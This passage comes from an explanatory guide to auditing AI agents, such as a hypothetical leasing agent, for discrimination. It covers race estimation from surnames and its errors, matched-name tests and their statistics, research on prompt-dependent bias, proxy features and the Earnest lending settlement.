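| Extra documents | Share of people asked for more than the standard list | The ratio depends on whether the auditor counts those asked or those spared |
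| Abandoned chats | Share who leave, and the agent's last message to them | Some people leave for reasons unrelated to the agent |

The comparison in the price row can miss a disparity in approvals. If the agent approves only the strongest applicants from group B, their average price will compare well with group A's, and the harm will show up only in the approval rate. For documents, if the agent asks 20% of group A and 32% of group B for extra ones, the shares not asked are 80% and 68%. Their ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though the agent asks group B for extra documents 1.6 times as often.

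An auditor who tests 20 outcomes at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the agent treats everybody alike. Choosing the main outcomes before looking at the results reduces this risk, as does using a stricter threshold for the rest.

### When the deployer does not know who is in which group

These measurements assume that the auditor knows each person's group, but often nobody does. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that Regulation B, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity except for mortgages, where another statute requires it. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* traces the restriction to a worry that malicious lenders could use the data to discriminate. It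 adds that voluntary forms produce skewed samples when the trait is sensitive, because some people have good reason not to answer. Employers' federal reports on their staff would not supply this information for applicants or customers, and the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending those reports.

The standard workaround is to estimate race from a person's surname and address. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), gives each person a probability of belonging to each group:

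P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [the sum of P(q | s) × P(g | q) over every group q]

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, taken from a census table of surnames. P(g | r) is the share of group r's members who live in area g. If 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood contains 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents, then P(r | s) × P(g | r) is 0.00012 for Black and 0.00006 for white. Someone with that surname in that neighbourhood therefore has a two-thirds probability of being Black.

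Starting with Ally Bank in 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used such estimates in a series of cases against car lenders. Critics questioned whether estimates could support penalties of that size. The industry treated the bureau's 2014 paper on the method as unofficial permission to use it. Black and colleagues found that lenders nervous about collecting race data tested with BISG instead. Many of these lenders give demographic data only to a separate compliance team. A deployer should likewise keep the estimates out of any file the agent can read.

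*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG gave the wrong group for 15.1% of voters in Florida. Xin and colleagues tested a variant that also uses first names. Among 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, it labelled about 81% correctly, but it labelled nearly a third of the Black voters as white (140,072 of 433,825).

Errors like these mix the groups. Suppose a proxy puts 30% of the leasing agent's group B into group A and 8% of group A into group B, and that the errors are unrelated to who gets approved. The auditor would then see selection rates of about 75% for group A and 58% for group B, a gap of under 18 points when the real gap is 27.

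In practice, errors in estimated race depend on things that affect approval. *STRATA* notes that BISG often labels minority residents of wealthy neighbourhoods as white. Those people are more likely to pass an income test, so the people left in the estimated minority group are poorer than the group as a whole, and the gap looks wider than it is. Xin and colleagues found something like this in car insurance prices. Based on voters' self-reported race, Black drivers faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white drivers. Blurring the groups alone would have cut the estimate to $1.71, but using estimated race raised it to $3.42. This was a harsh test, because they assigned each voter the average premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex, so location drove both the price and the race estimate. Leasing decisions depend less directly on an applicant's current address.

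More data does not fix this. Auditors usually either assign each person to a group when the probability of membership passes a cut-off, or count each person fractionally in every group. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that, under realistic assumptions, neither method's estimate converges on the true gap as the sample grows. With 50,000 cases, the auditor gets a very precise figure that may still be wrong, even if its z statistic is high.

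Some of the errors have known sources. BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives who share a surname often live near each other. Surnames missing from the census table get a generic estimate, which *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces with a prediction from a language-based model of names. BISG can also mislabel women who took the surname of a husband of another race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) calculates the resulting bias in one correction method as the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much they lower the chance of a correct label, and how much these women's outcomes differ from those of other women of their race. The bias is small if any of the three is close to zero.

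That correction method, called BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location who are alike in other recorded respects. This assumption is a particular weakness when auditing AI agents. A conventional scoring formula may never use the name, but a leasing agent reads it at the top of the application, and the name could affect its decision. The assumption would then fail in the very situation the audit is meant to detect.

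Where the law allows the deployer to ask applicants their race, the most reliable remedy is a sample of applicants who have stated it, which the auditor can use to measure the proxy's errors on the deployer's own customers. Without such a sample, the auditor generally cannot calculate a single figure for the gap from surnames and addresses, but Xin and colleagues describe methods for calculating the range of gaps consistent with the data. If that range includes zero, the estimates cannot establish that a disparity exists.

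## Testing an agent with matched cases

In a matched-case test, an auditor gives the agent two copies of an application that differ only in a cue to a protected trait, usually the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Because the auditor writes the applications, they don't need to guess anybody's race. The test can also show whether the agent reacts to the cue or to something else in the file, which replaying the log doesn't show.

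The design comes from field experiments in which researchers send employers résumés that are alike except for names that suggest race or sex, and count the responses. The usual reference is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. The test is easier to run on an agent. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names might notice, but an agent can judge each copy in a separate session with no memory of the other. The test is also cheap. Morla and colleagues put the cost of 1,080 such decisions at about $2.20 on Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5.

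### What a matched pair holds constant

Both copies of an application to our landlord list the same income, rent and documents under different names, so the written rule gives both the same result. If the agent still consistently favours one name, the cause must be how it applies the rule.

For the same reason, the test cannot detect the effect of the rule. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed, because a clerk would have turned away Black and white applicants without diplomas alike. A leasing agent that only ran the income test as code would treat every pair identically, and the landlord would still approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. To measure that gap, the auditor has to replay real applicants' files through the exact rule. A clean matched-case result advertised by a vendor is mostly evidence about disparate treatment.

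The test can also miss part of the execution effect. Suppose the agent accepts a slow payroll office as a "good reason" more readily than a double shift, and applicants in group B work double shifts more often. Both copies of a file contain the same excuse, so the agent will treat them alike, even though its interpretation of "good reason" reduces approvals for group B.

### A test of the leasing agent

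Suppose the auditor takes 200 late applications, removes addresses and other identifying details, and submits each twice, once under a name that suggests group A and once under a name that suggests group B.

| | Approved under name B | Refused under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under name A | 110 | 18 |
| Refused under name A | 6 | 66 |

In 176 pairs the name made no visible difference. The evidence is in the 24 pairs that split. If the agent ignored names, each split would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the auditor would expect about 12 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual counts are from an even division:

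McNemar's statistic = (18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 144 ÷ 24 = 6.0

Chance alone produces a value of 3.84 or more about one time in twenty, and a value of 6.0 or more about one time in seventy. With so few split pairs, it is safer to calculate the probability directly, treating the 24 pairs as coin tosses. This gives a p-value of 2.3%, which is still below the usual 5% threshold.

Ignoring the pairing would make the gap in approval rates look like chance. The rates are 64% under name A and 58% under name B. If an auditor treated these as 400 unrelated applications and used the two-proportion test from the previous section, z would be only 1.2. The impact ratio is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule.

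An applicant who earns ten times the rent and sends everything on time will be approved under any name, so matched pairs of such applicants add nothing to the test. Morla and colleagues sorted their invented cases into clear approvals, clear refusals and borderline ones. Haiku advanced 50.7% of the borderline candidates in hiring, which left plenty of room for a name to affect the decision, but it approved 93.8% of the borderline applications in lending, which left very little. An auditor should therefore concentrate on close calls. The 6-point gap then describes only those cases, not all the landlord's applicants, and should not be compared directly with the 7 points from the replay, which measure something different.

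### Why one run per name is not enough

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same file can get a different answer on a second try. Answers can still vary with the randomness turned off. Morla and colleagues ran a model on their own machine, set it to always choose the most likely word, and sent it an identical request three times. They got two different actions. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can cause this.

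An agent's decisions can vary randomly between runs, so some pairs will split even if names have no effect. McNemar's test allows for this because random splits should favor each name equally often. The flip rate doesn't allow for it, since it is just the share of pairs in which the decision changed, here 24 of 200, or 12%. Suppose the auditor resubmits every file under name A and 8% of the decisions change. Most of the 12% is then ordinary inconsistency, and it would be misleading to report that changing the name changed 12% of decisions.

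*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulates assigning hospital beds to pairs of patients who are clinically identical but differ in nationality, religion, body type or a proxy such as phone brand. It attributes any difference in outcome to the differing attribute, which would be right if the system always gave the same answer to the same input. A pipeline of several model calls may not, so the test also needs a baseline of identical patients run twice, which the paper omits.

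Extra runs also make small effects easier to see, since averaging cancels some of the noise. But five runs of 200 pairs don't count as 1,000 independent pairs, because all five runs of a pair use the same file. The auditor can compute each file's approval rate under each name and take the difference, which gives 200 numbers. A computer then randomly swaps the two labels within each pair thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 sets of matched cases with three runs each over 50 sets with two runs. The number of calls is nearly the same, and the third run gives a better estimate of the noise.

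Matched cases can reveal inconsistent decisions as well as gaps between groups. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), language models decided what compensation to offer on consumer complaints, apparently real ones sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Differences in writing style between social groups produced small but reliable gaps. Rewording a complaint also often changed the monetary decision, but little of that variation followed any group pattern. The study recommends that audits report average gaps and individual instability separately. It also recommends positive controls, which are cases where the facts change and the decision should too. Without them, an agent that approved everyone would look perfectly fair.

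### Comparing more than two groups

Many auditors want to compare several groups at once. Morla and colleagues found a mistake in how they had done this in an earlier draft of their own paper. They had submitted each profile under six kinds of name and measured the spread, meaning the highest score minus the lowest. To estimate the noise, they ran the same input twice and took the difference. The spread was about 2.4 times the noise, which they interpreted as substantial disparity.

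The two figures are not comparable. The highest of six random draws minus the lowest will usually exceed the difference between two random draws, for the same reason that six people differ more in height than two people do. If F(x) is the probability that a single score is no higher than x, the average spread of k scores that differ only by chance is

E[spread of k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

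The expression in brackets is the probability that x lies between the lowest score and the highest. This happens unless all k scores are below x, which has probability F(x)^k, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding a score can never shrink the spread, so the average spread can only rise with k. For noise that follows a bell curve, the average spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, a ratio of about 2.25. An agent with no bias would therefore appear to have a disparity of 2.25 times the noise, and the 2.4 in the earlier draft came almost entirely from this effect.

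| Groups compared | Inflation for scores | Inflation for yes/no decisions with a 10% approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

The last column matters most for an agent that rarely grants exceptions. If the leasing agent approves a certain kind of late file 10% of the time, whatever the name, two identical copies will get different answers 18% of the time, and six copies will fail to agree 47% of the time. An auditor who tested six names and reported that they changed the outcome in nearly half of the files would be mistaking random variation for an effect of the names. An auditor can avoid this error by measuring noise with the name unchanged, using as many runs per file as there are groups.

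### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues applied the corrected method to hiring, lending and medical triage. In each area, the model makes a yes/no decision and gives a number: a quality score from 0 to 100 for a job candidate, a price tier for a loan, or an urgency level for a patient. The researchers invented 24 hiring profiles and 12 each for lending and triage, and submitted each profile under names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

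They also varied how the model reached its decision. It could decide at once, reason step by step, stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or ask for one more piece of information. A fifth condition used a longer instruction that didn't ask the model to reason, to check whether prompt length explained any change. In June and August 2026 they collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The main results include Sonnet and Fable only for hiring, and only in two of the conditions.

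The correction removed most of the apparent disparity. Across 40 combinations of model, domain and condition, the spread exceeded the uncorrected noise level in 32 and the corrected level in 10. In several of those 10, Llama's repeated answers were so similar that there was almost no noise to compare the spread with. Excluding such cases, only two combinations were clearly above the noise. Both were from Llama, and neither consistently favored the same group across profiles.

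The researchers also tested whether the groups ranked in a consistent order by shuffling the labels within each profile, which can detect an effect too small to widen the spread. After they corrected for the number of tests, 4 of 34 combinations remained significant, all in hiring: Sonnet and Llama when each decided immediately, and Sonnet and Fable when each staged a debate. In all four, white-male-coded names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group. The group differences were a sixth to a third the size of the model's ordinary variation between runs.

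One of these results would also have failed the four-fifths rule. When deciding at once, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the white-male-coded candidates and 64.6% of the Black-female-coded ones, a ratio of 0.77. The other 33 combinations all had ratios of at least 0.8.

The direction of the hiring effect, with white-male-coded names scoring lowest, is tentative. The test shows that the group labels matter but not which group differs from the others, and each group had only five first names. When Haiku reasoned step by step, the gap was larger but just missed significance, and Black-male-coded names scored lowest. However, white-male-coded names came last or second to last for every model in both halves of the hiring profiles. The researchers still call the direction the claim they would most expect to fail in a replication. The absence of a detected effect in lending and triage is evidence only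 against large effects, because with that many profiles the test would detect a large effect about nine times in ten and a moderate one about half the time.

Each condition is a single model call and no tool ever runs, so the benchmark tests less than its name suggests. In the debate condition, one model plays both speakers. In the information condition, the model records a request for more information, then decides without an answer. For hiring, Haiku requested more information about 16.7% of the Black-female-coded candidates and 8.3% of the white-female-coded ones, but with 60 observations per group this difference is well within chance. The leasing agent can ask for pay slips three times and close the file when the applicant stops replying. A test with one call per decision cannot detect that kind of harm, as the researchers acknowledge.

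To test how an agent treats applicants during a conversation, the auditor needs a simulated applicant who answers the agent's questions from a fixed sheet of facts. The auditor uses the same sheet for both names. The two conversations may still diverge, and the auditor can compare the number of questions and reminders as well as the final decision.

### Testing under realistic conditions

Developers and deployers often respond to a bad matched-case result by adding an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well this works. They gave models real résumés with swapped names and one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little beyond the résumé and the question, the instructions left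 gaps close to zero between matched résumés.

The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, although the anti-bias instructions were still in place. The gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men in every model that showed them. Removing the diversity language from Meta's culture description made little difference.

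The racial gaps were hard to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no directly. The gaps vanished when the models explained their reasoning first, and came back when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. These are 2025 models, so the sizes may be out of date, but the finding that gaps depend on the prompt should last longer. It also makes the small effects in AgentFairBench less reassuring for a deployer, because those came from short profiles without any company's own instructions. A test of the leasing agent should use the landlord's full system prompt, the real tools and the current model version, and the auditor should repeat it when any of these changes.

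Reading an agent's explanations is no substitute for testing it with matched cases. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Changing the model's internal activity did work. The researchers compared this activity on inputs that suggested different races or sexes, found the direction in which it differed, and shifted it to the midpoint along that direction for every input. This cut the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually under 1. Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, and other models' scores fell by less. Landlords who use a model through a vendor cannot make this change themselves, because it requires access to the model's internals.

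*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested models that grade human call-centre workers, the "agents" of the title. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells software that grades these workers by asking fixed questions about a transcript, such as whether the worker greeted the customer. They altered names, pronouns and other details in 3,000 real transcripts and ran 18 models on the results. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes/no grades changed, depending on the model. More accurate models were not reliably fairer, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

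Changing only an ethnically coded name altered about 6% of grades on average, and adding linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish, raised this to nearly 10%. Some of that rise may come from the added words themselves, although another model checked that each altered transcript kept its meaning. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so these figures measure sensitivity to the cue, not how much any group lost. The largest effect was unrelated to identity: adding notes from the worker's earlier coaching changed up to 16.4% of grades. Deployers who put a customer's history into the system prompt, as OpenAI's template does, should vary that history in their tests too.

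### What else a name signals

A name on a résumé can suggest social class and birthplace as well as race, and names also differ in familiarity and ease of pronunciation. Morla and colleagues asked four models and ten people to identify the race implied by each name in their study, and all of them got every name right. But the raters' impressions of social class followed race closely, so a model that gave lower scores to names it associated with poverty would look like one that gave lower scores to Black applicants. Two of the rater models also rated the Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, against at most 10% for the other names. The researchers therefore decline to interpret the Hispanic results as effects of race.

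Title VII protects race and national origin but not class, so a deployer might argue that its agent responded only to class. That would be a weak defence if the agent's decisions still disadvantaged Black applicants more than others, because disparate impact does not depend on the reason for the disparity. But whether the agent responded to race or class does affect what the deployer should fix.

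An auditor can reduce the problem by using many names for each group, including both higher-status and lower-status ones. The auditor can then drop one name at a time to check whether a single unusual name drives the result. In AgentFairBench, the most influential name, Allison Schroeder, moved one hiring measure by 3.29 points, more than the group differences in the four significant results.

Other cues to race, such as college affiliation and dialect, have different associations from names, so a result that holds across several cues is more convincing than a result from one. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college alumni network, comparing Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. Models again favoured the candidates whose affiliation marked them as Black. Deleting names from applications before an agent reads them therefore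 does not make the applications anonymous.

### Agents that act for the customer

Matched cases can also test an agent that works for an applicant or a shopper. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to play people of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations, such as finding childcare or getting a rash treated. In each situation, 20 invented people from each group chose between two reasonable actions. The researchers collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently.

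One of the patterns coded in the atlas, and the most relevant to a business that writes rules, is whether a character followed a rule or worked around it. The atlas reports no comparison between groups on this pattern. The nearest thing is a comment from one of the 500 people hired to review the cases, who wondered whether a choice by the Asian characters reflected a stereotype about exploiting loopholes. That is one reader's impression of one case, so the atlas is not evidence that models portray any group as rule-breakers.

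The result on paperwork is clearer. In 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, against 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. If a personal assistant assumed its owner was less likely to use formal channels, it might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, and the owner would have fewer records for a later refund or appeal. A landlord's rule about documents would then disadvantage the owner even though the landlord's agent did nothing wrong.

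These results cannot show how common such behaviour is. The researchers searched for differences, rewrote situations that produced none up to three times, and did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts. The differences they found seem stable, however, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max ranked the groups in a similar order in more than 90% of the 306 situations the researchers retested.

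The human reviewers were less dependable. Each saw two cases at a time and chose the one that more deserved investigation. Different reviewers shown the same pair made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some reviewers accepted differences that matched their own stereotypes, such as men being less involved with children. A deployer that asks staff to pick out the concerning results of a matched-case test is likely to miss some of the real problems.

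### The missing study

A literature search found no published study that tests an agent on a deployer's written rule with that deployer's real customers and compares protected groups, though it could easily have missed one. The closest studies each lack part of this design. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used real records and fixed questions, but the people being judged were staff rather than customers. Borkakoty and colleagues used a real retailer's policy, but the shoppers were invented and the study measured differences by personality rather than protected group. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 loan applications against written policy rules and caught 11 of 13 known exceptions, along with some that human reviewers had missed. It also flagged some rules wrongly, and 11 applications are far too few to show whether such errors affect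 one group more than another.

Outside researchers would struggle to fill the gap, because the policy, the agent's full instructions and the customers' files all belong to the deployer.

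## How neutral rules and conversations act as proxies

A matched-case test changes a name and keeps the facts in the file the same. In real applications, the facts also differ between groups, and some of them reveal a person's race or sex even when nobody has told the agent. Such a fact is a proxy because it is tied closely enough to a protected trait to stand in for it.

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must be tied to a group before it is worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it. They told the EEOC about Evolv, a company whose software estimated which employees would soon quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between a person's home and workplace. Evolv knew that distance could also track race, because neighbourhoods are segregated, and stopped using it. Other companies used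 distance for the same purpose.

### What a voucher reveals

Suppose 30% of the leasing agent's group B and 8% of its group A hold housing vouchers. With 500 applicants in each group, that makes 150 voucher holders in group B and 40 in group A. The probability that a voucher holder belongs to group B is

P(B | voucher) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.08) = 0.79

When the groups differ in size, the auditor has to multiply each rate by that group's share of the applicants. If group B made up only 10% of applicants, the probability that a voucher holder belongs to group B would be 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.072) = 0.29, so most voucher holders would come from group A. A rule against vouchers would still exclude members of group B 3.75 times as often as members of group A. The auditor should therefore report the two rates along with the probability, because the probability depends on the mix of applicants even when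 the rates stay the same.

### Why the feature tracks the group

A landlord might choose a feature because it tracks race. The classic example of this kind of choice is redlining. After state and federal laws barred banks and insurers from considering race, many refused to serve mostly Black areas instead. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes this as intentional proxy discrimination. Choosing a feature for this reason is disparate treatment even if the rule is worded neutrally, so a landlord who wrote the income test to keep out group B would also be engaging in disparate treatment.

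The motive has to be the group itself, though, not merely something correlated with it. Prince and Schwarcz cite *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which an employer fired a worker whose pension was close to vesting. Pension status depends on years of service, which tend to rise with age. The U.S. Supreme Court held that age and years of service are still distinct, so firing someone over a pension is not in itself age discrimination. It would be if the employer had targeted pension status on the assumption that those workers were older.

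A feature can also be a hidden proxy, meaning that it predicts the outcome only because of its link to a group, though nobody chose it for that link. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims because it is a proxy for genetic information. Membership is also correlated with race, but race probably isn't the reason it predicts claims. The same feature can therefore be a proxy for one protected trait and only coincidentally correlated with another.

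Finally, a feature may matter to the decision in its own right and also be more common in one group. Distance from work may be an example, if long commutes wear people out whatever their race. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, count such features as proxies too, because relevant criteria can also reveal group membership. Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for practices that are useful to the business at least partly because they affect the group disproportionately.

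The law usually treats both hidden proxies and relevant but unevenly distributed features as disparate impact, since nobody intended the harm. That may change once the deployer learns of the discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz assume that discrimination by an algorithm is unintentional unless a person builds it in or, at the very least, knows about it and keeps using the algorithm. On that view, a landlord who reads an audit describing a hidden proxy and changes nothing risks a disparate treatment claim. This is the article's assumption, not a settled rule, but a deployer's lawyers should consider it before commissioning an audit.

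Barocas and Selbst explain why the disparate impact test handles accurate proxies poorly. If a model predicts badly, a plaintiff can argue that the employer should have fixed it. But a model that predicts a job-related trait well is likely to count as valid, even if it does so by reproducing an existing inequality.

### Telling a hidden proxy from a relevant feature

An auditor can separate the two by checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. Suppose our landlord believes voucher holders are more likely to miss rent, and has the payment records to check. The invented figures below describe two scenarios in which that belief looks correct.

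| Share who miss rent | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden proxy:* voucher holders | 5% | 15% | 12.9% |
| *Hidden proxy:* other tenants | 5% | 15% | 9.3% |
| *Relevant feature:* voucher holders | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| *Relevant feature:* other tenants | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the hidden-proxy world, voucher holders miss rent no more often than other tenants in the same group. They miss rent more often overall only because 79% of them belong to group B, which misses rent more often for some reason the landlord hasn't measured. In the other world, having a voucher predicts missed rent as well within each group as it does overall. The landlord's records would look much the same in both worlds unless they included each tenant's group.

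The two more common tests don't make this distinction. One predicts the group from the feature. Guessing "group B" for every voucher holder and "group A" for everyone else would be right for 610 of 1,000 applicants (61%), compared with 50% for a coin toss. An auditor might call that link weak, but it is weak only because most of group B holds no voucher. The test also misses combinations, since an email provider, a commute and an employer may each predict race poorly but together predict it well. And a high score doesn't show that the agent uses the feature.

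The other test removes the feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. In both worlds the landlord's predictions would get worse without voucher status, so the landlord can't tell from this test which world it is in. If the predictions don't get worse, other features may carry the same information. A scoring model without access to voucher status may pick it up from the applicant's current address, in which case the disparity will remain. A landlord also has payment records only for the people it accepted, which makes all of these tests less reliable.

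Prince and Schwarcz recommend a fix that economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. The business first fits its model with the protected trait included, so that other features get no weight for standing in for the trait. It then assigns every applicant the population average for the trait when making predictions. In the hidden-proxy world, the fitted model would give vouchers a weight of zero and group B a weight of 10 percentage points. With everyone set to the average, halfway between the groups, it would predict a 10% risk for every applicant. In the other world, it would still predict 15% for voucher holders and 5% for the rest.

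This method requires the business to collect the protected trait and, in a sense, to use it, so Prince and Schwarcz doubt that it is clearly legal. They also worry that a firm which learned how well a trait predicts might be tempted to discriminate on purpose. The method suits a scoring formula with weights, but a language model has no separate weight for vouchers to adjust. Karvonen and Marks applied a similar idea to their models' internal activity, shifting every input to the midpoint between groups.

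### Whether an agent will go looking for proxies

Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by AI is virtually inevitable when the law forbids the use of a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. A model trained to minimise insurance claims will use whatever data stands in for a genetic test, such as spending, location or television habits. Banning the obvious proxies only makes the model rely on obscure ones.

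The risk of proxy discrimination is much lower when the trait predicts the outcome only through something measurable. If race predicts missed rent only because it is tied to savings, a landlord who can see savings gains nothing by also considering race. Collecting more information about each applicant can therefore reduce proxy discrimination, but it also reduces privacy, and Prince and Schwarcz are not sure the benefit justifies that loss.

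The evidence from lending is mixed. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises a 2022 study of US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, which found that replacing a traditional model with machine learning widened the differences between racial groups. This happened mainly because the more flexible model found relationships the old one missed, rather than because any input resembled race, which suggests disparities can grow even when inputs do little to stand in for race. A second mortgage study, by Bartlett and colleagues, found that algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than others, though by less than traditional lenders did.

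None of this applies directly to the leasing agent. The vendor didn't train its language model on the landlord's unpaid rent, so training didn't steer the model toward whatever predicts it. The agent's reactions come from associations in its training text, and these need not predict anything useful to the landlord. If the agent calls a tenant-scoring tool, however, Prince and Schwarcz's argument applies fully to that tool.

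### The Earnest settlement

Proxies can enter through rules that people write by hand, as in the case of the student lender Earnest. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), a press release from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes the case as one about AI underwriting. According to the settlement agreement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the disputed model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, for which people picked the variables and weights they thought would predict default.

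One of the variables was the cohort default rate, which the U.S. Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default on their loans. Earnest used it until September 2017. The Attorney General alleged that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. A college's default rate describes an applicant's fellow students, so a careful borrower can be treated as a higher risk because other people missed payments. The agreement doesn't report whether the rate still predicted repayment among borrowers of the same race, so it doesn't establish whether the rate was a hidden proxy for race or a relevant feature that was unevenly distributed across racial groups.

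The other rule was a filter. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, before they had submitted a full application and without considering whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin. Almost everyone the rule excluded came from another country, but many people from other countries are citizens or hold green cards and would have passed. A test that predicted national origin from whether applicants passed the filter would therefore understate the problem.

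Earnest denied the allegations, so the settlement doesn't establish that either rule was illegal, but it does show what an enforcer looked for. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate the earlier lending decisions. A model built that way can preserve a proxy's effect after the business deletes the original variable.

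Applicants had little chance of spotting this because staff chose the reasons in loan rejection letters from a drop-down menu, and various versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the cohort default rate, college rankings and the green-card filter, and it may not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. Prince and Schwarcz would expect a ban on particular inputs to achieve little by itself. But Earnest must also test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and its models may not replicate the green-card filter in another form. The same test makes sense for an agent. If our landlord deleted a green-card requirement from the instructions but the agent still asked for a US passport as proof of identity, the agent would be applying the old rule in another form.

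### What a conversation adds

A rule uses the features its author wrote down. An agent that talks to people also receives everything that comes with the messages.

| Cue | What it may stand in for | How it could affect the leasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Race, sex, national origin | The agent gives one applicant the benefit of the doubt |
| Dialect | Race | The same excuse seems less credible |
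| Fluency | National origin | The agent misreads a reason, or doesn't ask for one |
| Reply times | Shift work, disability | The agent closes a file after a long silence |
| Device | Income, age | The document reader fails on a poor photo of a pay slip |
| Remembered history | Past disadvantage | Notes from an earlier refusal make the agent stricter |

Some of these proxies are partly legitimate. The landlord's 48-hour deadline makes reply times relevant, so the auditor has to ask whether the agent penalizes slow replies more than the rule requires. Device details are easier to deal with, because the agent doesn't need them and the vendor can delete them.

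Remembered history is the hardest cue to assess because it may mix facts about the applicant with the results of earlier mistakes. Barocas and Selbst warned that a computer that learns from an employer's past decisions will treat them as correct. If the employer consistently rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, the computer may learn to do the same. An agent that reads "refused in March, incomplete documents" in its notes faces a similar problem on a small scale. The documents may have been incomplete because an earlier version of the agent never asked for them.

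The best-known evidence on dialect, now mostly of historical interest, comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the people who had written them, without mentioning race. The models described the writers of African American English more negatively and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials, the models convicted these writers more often and chose the death penalty for them more often. When the prompts named the race, the newer models answered much more favourably, so training had taught them to avoid open prejudice but had not removed their reaction to dialect.

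The newest model tested in that paper was GPT-4, which is several generations old. More recent tests on business tasks, such as *Same Facts, Different Remedy* on consumer complaints and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' study of call-centre grading, have found smaller effects of language. Those tasks are very different from describing a stranger's character, so the smaller effects may be due as much to the tasks as to better models. An auditor can rewrite the leasing agent's real messages in another dialect, keeping the facts the same, and have a speaker of that dialect check the result.

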